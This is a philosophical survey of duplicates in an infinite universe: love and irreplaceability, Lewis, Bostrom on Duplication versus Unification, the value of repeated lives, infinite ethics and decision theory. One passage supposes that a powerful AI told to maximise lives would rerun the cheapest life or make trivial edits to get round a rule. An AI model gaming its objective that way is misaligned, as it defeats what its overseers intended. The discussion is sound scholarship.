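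Mary's Replica, however, got her memories from Mary through the machine, while the daughter's duplicate in a distant region got hers from her own childhood with a different father. Parfit thought that any cause could provide the psychological connection that matters, but the two girls have no causal connection. Someone could therefore agree with Parfit about the Replica and still deny that the duplicate is a continuation of the daughter. A swap would also leave the original daughter in another man's house. If the father found out, he would presumably want her back, however well that man was looking after her.

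The evidence in this debate is mostly people's reactions to imaginary cases. Grau mentions research suggesting that people in different cultures have different intuitions about how names refer. In 2010 he knew of no similar research on intuitions about replacing a loved one.

### Whether partiality needs a reason

The philosopher Ingmar Persson argues that you have no reason to prefer the person you love to a double who has every quality you love in her. In his view, people cause us to love them by having certain features, so we really love the presence of those features, and anyone else who had them would do.

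Grau replies that this confuses the basis of love with its object. People first picked out water by its look and taste, but the word came to refer to H₂O. In the same way, a man might first notice a woman's laugh and end up loving the woman. The analogy shows that love for a particular person makes sense, though not that there is a reason for it.

The relationship could provide a reason to care about this person rather than her duplicate. Niko Kolodny, whose work Grau discusses, explains love as a way of valuing a relationship. The father brought up his daughter but not her duplicate, who has all the same qualities. "She is my daughter" is also a general kind of reason, since any father of a daughter can give it about his own. This seems a good answer to Persson, although someone could still ask why it should matter so much who brought up whom. Grau doubts that the relationship is enough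 on its own.

Grau answers that no further reason is needed. He takes this from Kenneth Henley, who argued that any reason for valuing something could in principle apply to something else, so no reason can single out one individual. For Henley, valuing a person as an individual is neither rational nor irrational. Mark Johnston adds that people who ask for a justification of special concern usually want to know how it makes the world go better, but nothing more basic justifies wanting that either.

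People could also defend prejudice by appealing to what comes naturally. Johnston allows for this by treating natural concerns as reasonable only until reflection gives us grounds to reject them. Discovering duplicates doesn't seem to give us such grounds. The father's belief that his daughter was irreplaceable never depended on the idea that nobody else could have her laugh, so he has no reason to love her less if somebody does.

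Parfit accepted that if it is irrational to care especially about one loved person rather than her duplicate, it is also irrational to care especially about oneself. The jogger would then have no basic reason to mind whether she or her duplicate had toothache. *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* argues for the much weaker conclusion that existing theories still don't fully explain why we regard loved ones as irreplaceable.

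### Lewis on other possible worlds

Philosophers had a similar argument about possible worlds. David Lewis believed that every way things could have been is how they are in some world, and that all these worlds are as real as ours. Robert Adams asked what would then be wrong with doing evil, since the same evil will occur in another world if it doesn't occur in this one. Lewis (1986) discusses this problem in the section "A Road to Indifference?" of *On the Plurality of Worlds*.

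He replied that our wants are mostly about ourselves. *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (Cresswell 2005) gives the example of a man who wants to win a lottery and isn't consoled by knowing that if he doesn't win, someone else will. Lewis thought that morality works in much the same way, and wrote of evils in other worlds, "They aren't your evils."

Lewis called our moral aims "egocentric", but Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that Lewis meant this broadly. Concern for one's family, one's country, or one's planet and its inhabitants would all count. Only someone who wanted to maximise the good of everyone in every world would have a problem. Lewis thought that even an ethics covering everyone in our own world was too impartial, calling it "a betrayal of our particular affections".

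Cresswell accepts the reply for self-interest but finds it strange as a claim about morality. People also say "we are responsible for our own" about poverty overseas, and many others reject that attitude. But one can agree with Lewis about other worlds without adopting it, because we can help people overseas but not people in other possible worlds, or our duplicates if they are permanently out of reach.

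Cresswell's own answer to Adams is that, in Lewis's theory, "someone like you saves the child in another world" means only that you could have saved the child, which makes it worse to have let the child drown. This answer doesn't work for duplicates in distant regions, because they are part of the actual universe and what they do really happens.

Cresswell discusses a case from the philosopher Mark Heller in which Roz on Earth and Lisa on a distant planet each see a child drowning. Linked electrons in their brains guarantee that exactly one of them will decide to attempt a rescue. Heller thinks Roz may have no clear duty to save the child in front of her, since one child will live and one will die whatever she does. If people and their duplicates were linked like this, a father who comforted his daughter might be leaving another girl to cry. But the argument for copies in infinite space assumes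 that distant regions develop independently, so a rescue here doesn't prevent one there. Whether the rescue also improves the universe as a whole is a separate question, and Knutzen argues in *Every History* that it does not.

### Creating people in a Big World

Yudkowsky (2008), in *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, uses the term "Big World" for a universe so large compared with the range of things that could exist in it that every plausible person is born somewhere. If you decide not to create someone in a Big World, you affect only whether she exists here as well as elsewhere, whereas in a small universe she might never exist. Yudkowsky concludes that in a Big World, creating people matters less than it would in a small universe, and the welfare of those already here matters more.

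He imagines 999 babies born in happy regions for every one born in an unhappy region. The happy regions could create ten times as many babies, each with a tenth of the quality of life. This would raise the share of babies born in happy regions from 99.9% to 99.99%, but he thinks it would be a bad trade. He also rejects killing people to replace them with happier babies, because the babies would have existed somewhere anyway and the people killed would have shorter lives.

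Yudkowsky admitted that he was confused about this kind of reasoning. Commenters on his post pointed out that if we can't change how often a given person exists across the universe, it is hard to see how we can change how often her life goes well. One asked how you could change P(A|B), the probability of A given B, if you can't change P(A) or P(B). Here B could be the birth of a certain kind of person and A a happy life. Strictly, you could, because P(A|B) is P(A and B) divided by P(B), and P(A and B) can change while P(A) and P(B) stay the same. But if all the totals are fixed, P(A and B) is fixed too, and so is P(A|B).

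The argument works in a finite universe. Suppose a certain kind of person is born in 1,000 regions and is happy in 900 of them, or 90%. Making one of the unhappy ones happy raises the share to 90.1%. Creating another happy one instead raises it only to 901 out of 1,001, or 90.01%. So if the happy share is what matters, improving a life does about ten times as much good as creating one. In an infinite universe, neither act changes the share, and this reason for improving lives rather than creating them disappears. Yudkowsky hoped that the universe would turn out to be finite in the relevant sense, with identical regions adding together instead of counting separately.

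He also suggested that we might be able to change how much of a person exists, even if we can't change whether she does. The economist Robin Hanson replied that we could then also want more of everyone to exist, which would again be a reason to create people.

Another commenter noticed that caring about shares would favour rare kinds of people. If someone's kind is born in only ten regions, making one unhappy life happy raises the share by ten percentage points instead of 0.1. Anyone following this rule would neglect their neighbours, who are probably of a common kind, and look for the strangest beings available, which is nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted.

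A simpler version of his argument doesn't depend on shares. He says that if Earth were the only planet, mathematicians would have good reason to share every result, because a theorem that nobody here proved would stay unknown for ever. With countless Earths, they could avoid spoilers so as to enjoy working out the best theorems for themselves. Similarly, one reason for creating people is to make sure that all kinds of people exist. In a Big World they already do, so this reason no longer applies. The reasons for helping people who are already here still apply, so helping them becomes more important relative to creating others. Yudkowsky calls these people "already our responsibility", which would be just as true if there were only one Earth.

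### The wish that our civilisation survive

Duplicates are no comfort to someone who fears nuclear war because of the particular people and institutions it would destroy. But Knobe and colleagues think people want our civilisation to survive for a mixture of reasons, and duplicates do affect some of those reasons.

Yudkowsky's argument applies to anyone who regrets that the people of later centuries would never be born. They will get their wish if they wanted people of that kind to exist somewhere, but not if they wanted our own descendants to exist, because the people born on other Earths will be descended from somebody else.

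Someone who was wrong to fear for the whole universe might still be right to fear for our part of it. Our civilisation could be the only one in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe. Its end would then leave no one in the part of the universe we can see, and the surviving civilisations would be much too far away to visit.

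## Whether another copy adds value

Someone who wants every copy of Earth to flourish still has to decide how much each copy counts. A second copy of a happy life might add as much value as the first, less, or none. The answer depends partly on whether two matching brains have two experiences or share one.

### One experience or two

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two conscious brains that match down to the last atom. He calls the view that they have two separate streams of experience Duplication, and the view that they share one stream Unification. The question is how many experiences there are, not how many people, since one person might have two identical experiences at once, or two people might share one.

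Bostrom argues that the choice between Duplication and Unification affects what we should do, so the dispute is more than verbal, even though everyone agrees that there are two brains. Suppose a scientist could copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Duplication is true, copying the brain would create more pain, which is a strong reason not to do it. If Unification is true, copying it would add no pain, so that reason would not apply.

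In an infinite universe the same reasoning applies to every brain. Bostrom's argument against Unification runs as follows:

1. If the universe is infinite, every possible state of a human brain occurs somewhere, whatever we do.
2. If Unification is true, putting another brain into a state that already occurs adds no new experience.
3. So if the universe is infinite and Unification is true, nobody can cause pain, pleasure or any other experience.
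4. But we can cause pain, even if the universe is infinite.
5. So if the universe is infinite, Unification is false.

The first premise is the argument for copies in infinite space, applied to brains. Someone who doubts it should still find Unification strange, because it would make the harm of torture depend on the size of the universe. Duplication has no such consequence. It implies only that a torturer causes a pain that would not otherwise have existed, not that he raises the number of pains in an infinite universe, which is infinite anyway.

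### What a thermometer reading shows

Bostrom's other main argument, the one Tappenden tried to answer, is about evidence. Suppose the microwave background's temperature is either 2.7 K or 3.1 K (degrees above absolute zero), and one thermometer in a million shows the wrong value. If Duplication is true, 999,999 observers in a million see 2.7 when the temperature is 2.7 K, but only one in a million does when it is 3.1 K. Seeing 2.7 is therefore strong evidence that the temperature is 2.7 K.

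If Unification is true, each exact experience of seeing 2.7 or 3.1 exists once at either temperature, so having one of them is no evidence about which temperature is real. Bostrom adds that this would hold even if there were more possible ways of seeing 2.7 than of seeing 3.1, because that would be equally true at both temperatures. The case for an infinite universe rests partly on measurements of this kind, so anyone who also accepted Unification would lose much of the reason to believe the universe is infinite.

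### Zuboff's defence of Unification

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff traces his view to 1961, when he and a school friend discussed an Arthur C. Clarke story about duplicates in an infinite universe. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) imagines your brain and an exact duplicate at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same signals. A scientist swaps each quarter of your brain with the matching quarter of the duplicate, one at a time. You never seem to move, but the scientist could have reached the same result by exchanging the whole brains, and then you would have moved. Zuboff doubts that such a small difference in history could decide where you are, and concludes that you were at both ends all along, having a single experience.

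Bostrom answers that Duplication can easily describe the case, because there is one stream of experience at each end of the table throughout. There are two streams whether we say that the brains changed places or that only their matter did.

Zuboff compares an experience to a novel. A shop with two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* has only one novel, and if one copy burns, Huck himself is unharmed. In the same way, if a meteorite killed you halfway through a page, you would carry on reading wherever else in the universe that experience continued.

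The comparison with novels helps with one of Bostrom's complaints about Unification. He says it implies that your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain is ever in, and stop at 10:34. A defender can reply that all matching brains have the experience equally, just as every copy of a novel equally contains the novel.

The comparison with books helps less with pain. Printing more copies of a cruel book can do harm because more people will read it, but Unification implies that nobody new suffers when a brain in pain is duplicated.

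Zuboff's paper suggests a better reply. He imagines a hotel full of drugged sleepers, whose hosts either wake everyone or wake only those whose coin tosses match a set pattern. Zuboff goes further than Unification by holding that all conscious beings are one subject. On this view, he would wake up in either case, so he could not infer from waking what the hosts did. He would still bet that they woke everyone, because if they did, he would be right in a greater "amount of experiential content".

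If every extra brain adds to the amount of an experience, a defender of Unification can answer both of Bostrom's arguments. A torturer increases the amount of pain, and there is more experience of accurate readings than of faulty ones. But the people who wake in Zuboff's hotel have different experiences, so adding people also adds variety. Exact duplicates add no variety, so the amount of experience can grow only if we count brains. The view then describes two brains' worth of one pain, while Bostrom describes two pains, but it gives the same practical advice as Duplication.

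Zuboff also thinks the one subject should care equally about all sentient beings. That would rule out torture, but again only by counting beings instead of experiences. He still holds the view. In an excerpt from his 2025 book *Finding Myself*, included in Closer to Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism*, he again appeals to duplicates that trade parts.

### Dividing a computer in two

Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, gives a different reason to take Unification seriously. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, it is hard to say where one system stops and another starts. For example, we could equally well count a computer running a conscious program as several computers side by side, by thinking of each wire as divided lengthwise.

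Bostrom considers the same division. Drawing an imaginary line down every wire changes nothing, and neither does moving the two halves apart once they are insulated from each other. He concludes that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in. Before that, current blocked in the upper half of a wire would flow through the lower half. Afterwards, each half could process different inputs without affecting the other. By this test, brains on Earths beyond each other's horizons are clearly separate.

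Insulation could also cover only part of the machine, or work unreliably. Bostrom argues that in some such cases the number of identical experiences is not a whole number, so there could be more than one pain but fewer than two.

### Wei Dai's hundred simulations

Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, describes a case in which extra copies seem to matter very little. You learn that you and everyone else live in a computer simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running on separate servers. They never communicate, but they stay in step because they run the same program on the same data. The organisation that maintains them has almost run out of money, and you can choose what it does:

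- Option A: it keeps one copy running until the end of the universe and shuts down the other 99.
- Option B: it gambles its remaining money, with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 copies and a 99% chance of losing them all.

The expected number of surviving copies is one in both cases. Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would.

If every copy counts in full, A and B are both worth 1. If only the first copy counts, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.01. Under a rule in between, such as one where n copies are worth the square root of n, B is worth 0.01 × 10, or 0.1, and A is still better.

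Someone who cared only about their own simulation would have no reason to prefer A because, as one commenter pointed out, their own copy has a 1% chance of surviving under either option. A guarantees that some copy survives, so it appeals to people who care about more than their own copy.

Another commenter attributed the preference to risk aversion. Someone replied that people are usually risk-averse with money because the first $100 is worth more to them than the last. Explaining the preference in the same way would first require explaining why later copies are worth less.

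A further comment raises a stronger objection. Suppose somebody else is running 50 more copies, which are certain to continue. If only the first copy counts, it no longer matters whether the organisation chooses A or B, or whether it switches off all its servers and spends the money on having a good time. The commenter still thought switching everything off would be worse than A or B, which implies that copies count for something even when others are safe. In an infinite universe, other copies are always safe, so if you prefer A because extra copies add nothing, you have no reason to object to switching everything off.

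The square-root rule only partly avoids this result. With 50 copies safe elsewhere, A adds about 0.070 and B about 0.052, compared with 1 and 0.1 before. As the number of safe copies grows, both figures shrink towards zero.

Dai recognized a similar problem. If destroying copies matters little while one survives, we should hardly mind dying, as long as copies of us live on in other quantum branches or possible worlds. Dai didn't feel that way but had no theory to explain why. In the comments, Dai asked whether the preference for A came from a partial belief in Unification or from a separate judgement that two identical experiences are not worth twice as much as one. Dai listed the problem again in November 2025.

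### How many lives, and how much each is worth

Kent separates these two explanations with a thought experiment. Several 21-year-olds are dying, and the only way to continue their lives is to scan their brains and run them as software. We can give N different people one life each, or run exactly the same life of one of them, Alice, N times. All the lives are equally good, and none affects anything outside the computers. If each life is worth V, both choices are worth N × V, and copying Alice is probably cheaper because it takes only one scan.

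Many people would still rather save N different people than N identical ones. Kent calls the view that N identical lives are worth less than N different ones "replication inferiority". "Replication futility" is the stronger view that N identical lives are worth no more than one. Unification would explain why repetition is futile. But Kent points out that someone could accept each run of Alice's life as a separate experience and still think the repeats have no value.

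It is harder to say why additional copies would be worth less. An eleventh orange pleases us less than the first because we have had enough oranges. This doesn't apply to copies of Alice, since nobody outside the simulation meets her and no copy remembers the others. Kent also mentions that it seems unfair to give Alice N lives and everyone else none. That is a reason to choose different people when we can, but it doesn't show that another run of Alice's life is worth nothing when the computer would otherwise be idle.

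Derek Parfit considered a person who divides into two. He noted that the two resulting lives would together last twice as long as the rest of the original life would have, yet he judged division to be only about as good as ordinary survival. Kent takes this as a sign that Parfit leaned towards futility, though Parfit never explained why the extra years counted for so little.

Whatever we decide about exact copies should apply to very close ones. Kent imagines a glitch that briefly changes the shade of one point in Alice's field of vision. This could hardly turn a worthless repeat into a life of full value. If we told a powerful AI to maximise the number of human lives, it might run whichever life needs the fewest resources over and over. If we then told it that identical lives don't count, it would make trivial changes to each one. To prevent this we would need a measure of how similar two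 lives are, and Kent worries that such a measure might give some living people less weight because they resemble each other. The problem is worse in an infinite universe, where everyone has near-duplicates and futility would make almost every life redundant.

### Copies with the same interests

Software is easy to copy, so these questions may have practical consequences. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) forecasts that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s. He defines them by observable traits such as lasting goals and a stable personality, whether or not they are conscious. Because people can clone such systems, he counts them by the roles they fill, so one model that acts as a virtual friend to 100 people counts as 100. Those 100 would not be exact duplicates because their conversations would differ.

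Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, propose that exact copies of an artificial agent are separate subjects with the same interests. They argue that if an agent's welfare consists in achieving its goals, the welfare at stake does not grow in proportion to the number of copies. Deleting one copy need not harm anyone while another continues its projects, though the potential harm grows as the copies become less alike. They accept that if welfare depends on experience, each copy may have to count separately. They also make an exception for an agent committed to the survival of its own particular copy.

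The same exception should cover every anchored goal. If an asteroid sterilises one of two matching Earths, only the woman on that Earth fails to get what she wanted for "this planet", so she and her duplicate had two separate interests. Copies can share a single interest only when the goal is descriptive, such as wanting somebody to prove a certain theorem.

### Four ways to value a repeated world

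Schwitzgebel compares a universe that runs once and ends with one that runs twice in exactly the same way, and with one that repeats for ever, as Nietzsche's demon promised. To avoid Leibniz's objection that identical runs would be the same run, he supposes that each has a unique tag. He describes four ways to value the repeats. Equal value means that repeats add nothing, and linear value means that each adds as much as the first run. With diminishing returns, a second run adds something, but less than the first did. With loss of value, it makes the whole worse. The table shows what these could mean if one run is worth 100:

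| Rule | One run | Two runs | Infinitely many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear value | 100 | 200 | infinite |
| Diminishing returns, each run worth half the one before | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Diminishing returns, every repeat worth 50 | 100 | 150 | infinite |
| Loss of value, every repeat subtracting 20 | 100 | 80 | infinitely bad |

Unification leads to equal value if only experiences matter. Duplication is compatible with all four rules.

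People who favour equal value or loss often appeal to uniqueness, arguing that if there were a billion *Mona Lisas*, none would be worth much. Schwitzgebel suspects this reflects what people will pay for scarce things, and that it may not apply to a whole world.

To argue that repetition has value, Schwitzgebel imagines a goldfish that forgets everything after 30 seconds. It swims round a ring-shaped pool every two minutes, and on each lap it has exactly the same experiences and greets the same passing fish as a stranger. If someone stopped it and explained the situation, it would still want to go on, and Schwitzgebel thinks it would be right. He allows that the first lap may be special and that later laps may make it less so. Diminishing returns is the correct rule as long as each new lap adds more than it takes away. If the amount added also never shrinks towards zero, endless repetition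 has infinite value.

One weakness of the comparison is that the goldfish is a single animal that could lose its future, whereas if the universe ended after one run, nobody would survive to miss out on the next. To make the cases more alike, suppose the fish dies after each lap and an exact duplicate replaces it. Some people will doubt that there is any reason to create another fish, but they would probably say the same about the first one. They doubt that creating happy animals adds value at all, which has little to do with repetition.

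Pain is a clearer test. Suppose every new fish gets the same electric shock halfway round. Anyone who could switch off the current should do so, even after a thousand identical shocks, but there would be no point if repeats made no difference. This counts heavily against the view that many identical instances of suffering are no worse than one, and it seems wrong even to say that the thousandth shock is less bad than the first.

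Someone might therefore discount repeated goods but not repeated harms. Suppose each run contains 100 units of good and 40 of bad, and the good in each repeat counts half as much as in the run before. One run is then worth 60, two are worth 70, and three are worth 55. By the fifth run the total is below zero, and if the world repeats for ever it becomes infinitely bad, although a single run was worth having. This doesn't happen if the good in every repeat counts for the same 50 units, because each repeat then adds 10.

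### Helping one copy among many

Suppose a doctor can cure a patient who has infinitely many duplicates. Some of the duplicates' doctors will cure them and others won't, so both the cured life and the uncured life will occur infinitely often whatever this doctor does. Say that a cured life is worth 100 on its own and an uncured one is worth 40.

If repeats make no difference, the cure doesn't improve the universe, because both kinds of life exist anyway. The doctor could still want this patient to recover. A rule that repeats reduce value might suit a collector of paintings, but a doctor shouldn't follow it, because its result is even stranger. If each repeated life subtracts a fifth of its own worth, a cured life counts as −20 and an uncured one as −8, so the cure makes things worse by 12.

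If repeats have diminishing value, the result depends on whether that value shrinks towards zero. If each repeat is worth half as much as the one before, the eleventh cured life adds about a thousandth of what the first did, and after infinitely many, another adds nothing. If a repeat always keeps half its original value, the cure adds 30. Schwitzgebel's verdict on an endless universe requires that the added value not shrink towards zero, and this condition matters just as much in the doctor's case.

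If value is linear, the cure is worth the full 60 units however many other patients recover. But the universe contains infinite value with or without those 60 units, so the doctor needs a way to compare infinite totals before she can say that the cure makes the universe better.

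## Whether a local act changes anything in a universe of copies

When the doctor cures her patient, one person's life goes better in a universe that already contains infinitely many good lives. Knutzen thinks that an act like this makes no difference to how good the universe is. He calls his argument Every History. It has two premises:

- The universe contains every finite history that the laws of physics allow.
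- Nothing we do affects which of these histories occur.

He concludes that nothing we do changes the moral quality of the world as a whole.

### The two premises

The argument needs only near-duplicates, not exact ones, as long as some of their lives match ours up to a decision and then go differently. Knutzen's example is Gavrilo Princip, who shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Elsewhere, a duplicate of Princip decides not to shoot, and the First World War never starts. Knutzen applies this only to options that are "live" for the person choosing, since there may be things that neither Princip nor any of his duplicates would do.

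Someone could object that the possible histories might have large gaps between them. Perhaps the history closest to ours is one in which complex animals never evolved, so no duplicate of Princip decides not to shoot. Knutzen replies that something would have to stop particles from forming histories that split at a human decision, and we have no reason to think anything does. He adds that the argument would still work if only 95% of the possible histories occurred, because our choices would not affect which 95%.

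To explain the second premise, Knutzen imagines that you can help a woman called Ayumi with very little sacrifice, and that two thirds of your duplicates help their own Ayumi. If you help, Ayumi is better off than she would have been, so you have made a local difference. To make a global difference, you would have to change which histories occur or how common they are. But histories with and without help occur whatever you do, and the two-thirds share comes from the laws of physics. Knutzen concludes that your choice is "self-locating rather than world-determining", meaning that it settles which kind of history you are in but not which kinds exist.

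If that is right, a moral principle of promoting value in the universe is impossible to follow. Knutzen thinks we should read it as "promote value around here". "Around here" could still cover a huge region, perhaps everything we could ever affect.

He takes it for granted that you should help Ayumi, and asks which moral theories can explain why. If an argument implies that it doesn't matter what we do, he thinks it is much more likely that the argument contains a mistake than that we have no reason to help people in need.

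### What one act of help adds

Suppose a large sphere around you contains 3,000 people facing this choice, and that 2,000 of them help if you do. If you don't help and everyone else acts as before, 1,999 of them help. The table shows what happens as the sphere grows, if the share who help stays at two thirds:

| People choosing | Number who help if you do | Number who help if you don't | Difference in total | Difference in share |
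|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 thousand | 2,000 | 1,999 | 1 | about 1 in 3 thousand |
| 3 million | 2,000,000 | 1,999,999 | 1 | about 1 in 3 million |
| 3 billion | 2,000,000,000 | 1,999,999,999 | 1 | about 1 in 3 billion |

Your help adds one to the total in every sphere that includes Ayumi, however large. The difference it makes to the share shrinks towards zero as the sphere grows, so the limiting frequency is two thirds whatever you do.

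Knutzen is therefore right that you cannot change which kinds of history occur or how common they are, but you do change what happens at one place. His conclusion follows only if the value of the universe depends on the kinds of history and their frequencies, and not on which particular people get help. He defines the moral quality of the world as everything relevant to how good it is, and whether Ayumi gets help seems relevant.

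Knobe and colleagues accept the same physics but reject his conclusion. They think someone who believes in infinitely many copies can still say that the universe would be better if you did one thing rather than another, as long as "better" doesn't mean having a larger total. They contrast the actual universe, which could have been different because Ayumi might not have got any help, with Lewis's possible worlds. Nobody can improve the whole collection of those worlds, because it could not have been any different.

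### Comparing infinite totals

In 1997, the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed rules for ranking worlds that contain infinite value. Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) gives a simplified version. One rule compares two worlds with the same people. The first world is better if every finite group of these people can be enlarged to a finite group that has a higher total in the first world, and that still does after any further finite enlargement. In your choice, adding Ayumi to the group is enough. Every finite group that includes her has a higher total if you help, so helping makes the world better.

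Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, use a related principle that compares two outcomes by taking the difference in value at each place and adding up the differences. In one of their examples, the first outcome is worse by one unit at one place, better by one unit at two places, and the same at infinitely many others. The differences add up to 1, so the first outcome is better, even though both contain infinite value. If helping Ayumi is worth one unit, the difference is 1 for her and 0 for everyone else, so helping is again better. They know of only three proposals for extending total utilitarianism to infinite worlds that reject this principle. With Ord's hyperreal numbers, the total is also exactly one unit larger if you help.

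Tarsney and Wilkinson extend the principle to uncertain outcomes by comparing probabilities at each place. Suppose Ayumi is ill and has an 80% chance of recovery if you call a doctor, but a 60% chance if you only bring her medicine. If her recovery is worth one unit and your choice doesn't affect anyone else's chances, calling the doctor is better by 0.2 units.

None of these cases counts as an improvement under a rule that compares averages. Bostrom discusses one such rule, based on "value-density", the average value per unit of space and time. He concludes that one human being almost certainly can't change the value-density of an infinite world.

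The rules that favour helping also have problems. Bostrom describes a hotel with infinitely many rooms, in which two out of every three guests are happy. A stronger rule from Vallentyne and Kagan, which compares larger and larger regions of space, ranks this hotel above one where only one guest in three is happy. But the guests in one hotel could produce the pattern in the other by swapping rooms, so by this rule a world can become better or worse without anyone in it becoming better or worse off.

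This objection doesn't apply to the weaker rule, which ignores where people are and is all we need for Ayumi. However, a related puzzle described by Vallentyne (2001), in *Infinity in ethics*, does affect her case. Suppose the people who need help stand in an endless row with Ayumi at the front. Write 1 for each person who gets help and 0 for each who doesn't. If every second person gets help anyway, the two possible outcomes are:

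- You don't help: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …
- You help: 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

The running total is always one higher if you help. But you can also turn the first row into the second by moving every 0 two places to the right, the first 1 one place to the left, and each remaining 1 two places to the left. If rearranging the values in a row never makes it better or worse, the two rows are equally good, and helping Ayumi improves nothing.

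We therefore have to choose between two principles that both look reasonable. The first is that benefiting someone makes things better if nobody else loses. The second is that only the number of people at each level of welfare matters, even when the numbers are infinite. The second seems much harder to keep. If one person in four in an infinite row has help, and rescuers then reach another quarter of the people, infinitely many people have help and infinitely many don't, both before and after the rescue. The second principle thus implies that rescuing infinitely many people improved nothing.

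### Why this place should matter

Knutzen is willing to assume that one of these rules is correct, but he replies that it still wouldn't explain why we should care what happens in this particular place. He is arguing against impersonal consequentialism, which judges acts by their results from what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe", where no place is special. Some histories will include help for Ayumi and others won't, so he asks why it should matter which kind you are in.

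Knutzen asks the same question about human extinction. In some histories humanity dies out in the 22nd century, and in others it lasts until the 567th. Tarsney and Wilkinson's principle may imply that it would be better for humanity to survive here, but Knutzen thinks this doesn't explain why anyone with an impartial outlook should care how long humanity lasts in our history in particular.

An impartial person could answer that this place matters no more than any other, but is the only one where she can help. A doctor can treat the patient in front of her without thinking that this patient matters more than those in other hospitals. Calling the choice "self-locating" makes it easy to miss that she can help. A hotel guest who moves from a wet room to a dry one changes only where she is. If she turns off a tap that was about to flood her room, she keeps a room dry. Helping Ayumi is like turning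 off the tap, because it changes what happens to Ayumi and not just which history the helper is in.

Knutzen's challenge is stronger against someone who cares only about the overall pattern, such as the share of people who get help. That person can't achieve anything by helping Ayumi. Someone who accepts that a world is better when one person in it is better off and nobody is worse off can already explain why Ayumi matters, without treating her location as special.

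Knutzen prefers a different explanation, that helping may simply be the right way to respond to a person in need, whether or not it makes the universe better. He cites similar accounts of why humanity should survive. Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable in itself and that preserving it is the fitting response to that value. Samuel Scheffler adds that our projects and traditions give us a personal stake in humanity's future. Like the father's reason for comforting his daughter, these reasons don't depend on the size of the universe. Knutzen allows that a consequentialist could also build the agent's point of view into the theory. He considers his challenge strong but not necessarily decisive.

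### When copies choose alike

So far, we have assumed that your choice can change while everyone else's stays the same. This may be impossible if some of them are your exact duplicates. If the state of your brain and surroundings fully determines what you do, everyone in exactly that state will choose as you do.

Suppose that one in a million of the people who could help an Ayumi is in exactly your state. If you help, so do all of them, and the share of Ayumis who get help is higher by one in a million than if you don't. This difference is small, but unlike the difference you make alone, it doesn't shrink as the sphere grows. The true share of people in your state would be far smaller than one in a million, but on Garriga and Vilenkin's account it would still be above zero.

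Under strict recurrence, copies also make the same choices, so if the novelist watches television tonight, he does so in every cycle. Knobe and colleagues think this would make his decision seem enormously significant, as Nietzsche suggested when he called the thought of recurrence "the greatest weight". In their own cosmology, the decision doesn't have this significance, because infinitely many of his duplicates will make the opposite choice.

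His duplicates can differ from him in this way because chance affects what they do. If physics gives everyone in his state a 70% chance of working, then 70% of them will work and 30% will watch television. If he knew this figure, he would learn nothing more about the others from his own choice, and even while watching television he would know that most of them were working.

If he doesn't know what share of his duplicates will work, his choice is evidence about it. Suppose he thinks the share is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. Before he decides, he expects 50% of them to work. If he works, he should become 90% confident in the higher figure, and so expect 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of them to work. If he watches television, he should expect only 18%. His choice changes only his estimate, since the true share is the same in either case.

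### Whether the correlation is a reason to act

Philosophers disagree about whether the novelist should take this into account. Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it would bring about. On this view, the novelist should ignore what his distant duplicates do, because he can't influence them. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by what the person should expect to be true if they do it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) sums this up as "Choose the action with the best news value." If the novelist wants as many novels as possible written, learning that he has decided to work is good news about his duplicates, so it counts in favour of working.

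Knobe and colleagues discuss this in a footnote. They agree that if he works, he maximises the expected frequency with which his duplicates work, since most of them will probably choose as he does. But they assume it would be a mistake for him to aim at this, because he can't cause his duplicates to do anything. They say they are presupposing some form of causal decision theory, and they don't argue for it.

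Suppose there are only two copies, and they are sure to choose alike. Each can either take one unit of pleasure for herself or give two units to the other. Each gets one unit if both take and two if both give. A causal decision theorist who cares only about herself will take, because taking leaves her one unit better off whatever the other copy does. In a similar case in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), she reasons, "My action will not affect that of my twin." An evidential decision theorist will give, because her giving means that the other copy gives too. *Functional Decision Theory* proposes a third approach, in which an agent chooses as if she were settling the output of the decision procedure that both copies use, so she would also give.

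Bostrom applies the evidential view to an infinite universe. You alone can't change the average value of the universe, but all your physical copies taken together, which he calls "YOU", can. If you save a drowning child, this is evidence that your copies are saving drowning children too, so you should expect the average to be higher than if you had walked past. Someone who thinks only averages matter would then have a reason to save the child. Bostrom admits that causal decision theorists will not accept this argument. He suggests that they could still judge acts this way as a moral principle, much as some people judge an act by what would happen if everyone did it.

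The choice of decision theory matters a great deal for someone who wants to raise the average welfare of all Earths. If she treats her copies' choices as varying with her own, she prefers an even chance of 150 or 0 to a certain welfare of 60. A causal decision theorist would instead take the other copies' choices as given. Nothing that happened to her own planet would change the average, so she would have no reason to prefer either option.

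If the novelist just wants to finish his own book, both theories give the same advice, because news about other people's books isn't news about his. The same is true of the father comforting his daughter. Even someone who cares about every copy will often reach the same decision on either theory. If the helper loses one unit and Ayumi gains five, the same is true for every copy who helps. The correlation increases the total at stake but doesn't change which option is better.

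Distant agents who reason much as you do can change which of your options is better, even when they want different things. Suppose you most want there to be more art in the universe, and a stranger in another galaxy, who reasons much like you, most wants there to be less suffering. If you each work partly towards the other's goal, you might both get more of what you want. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) analyses such bargains, in which the parties never communicate. It assumes a finite number of agents, but notes that an infinite universe is the most likely setting for there to be enough of them.

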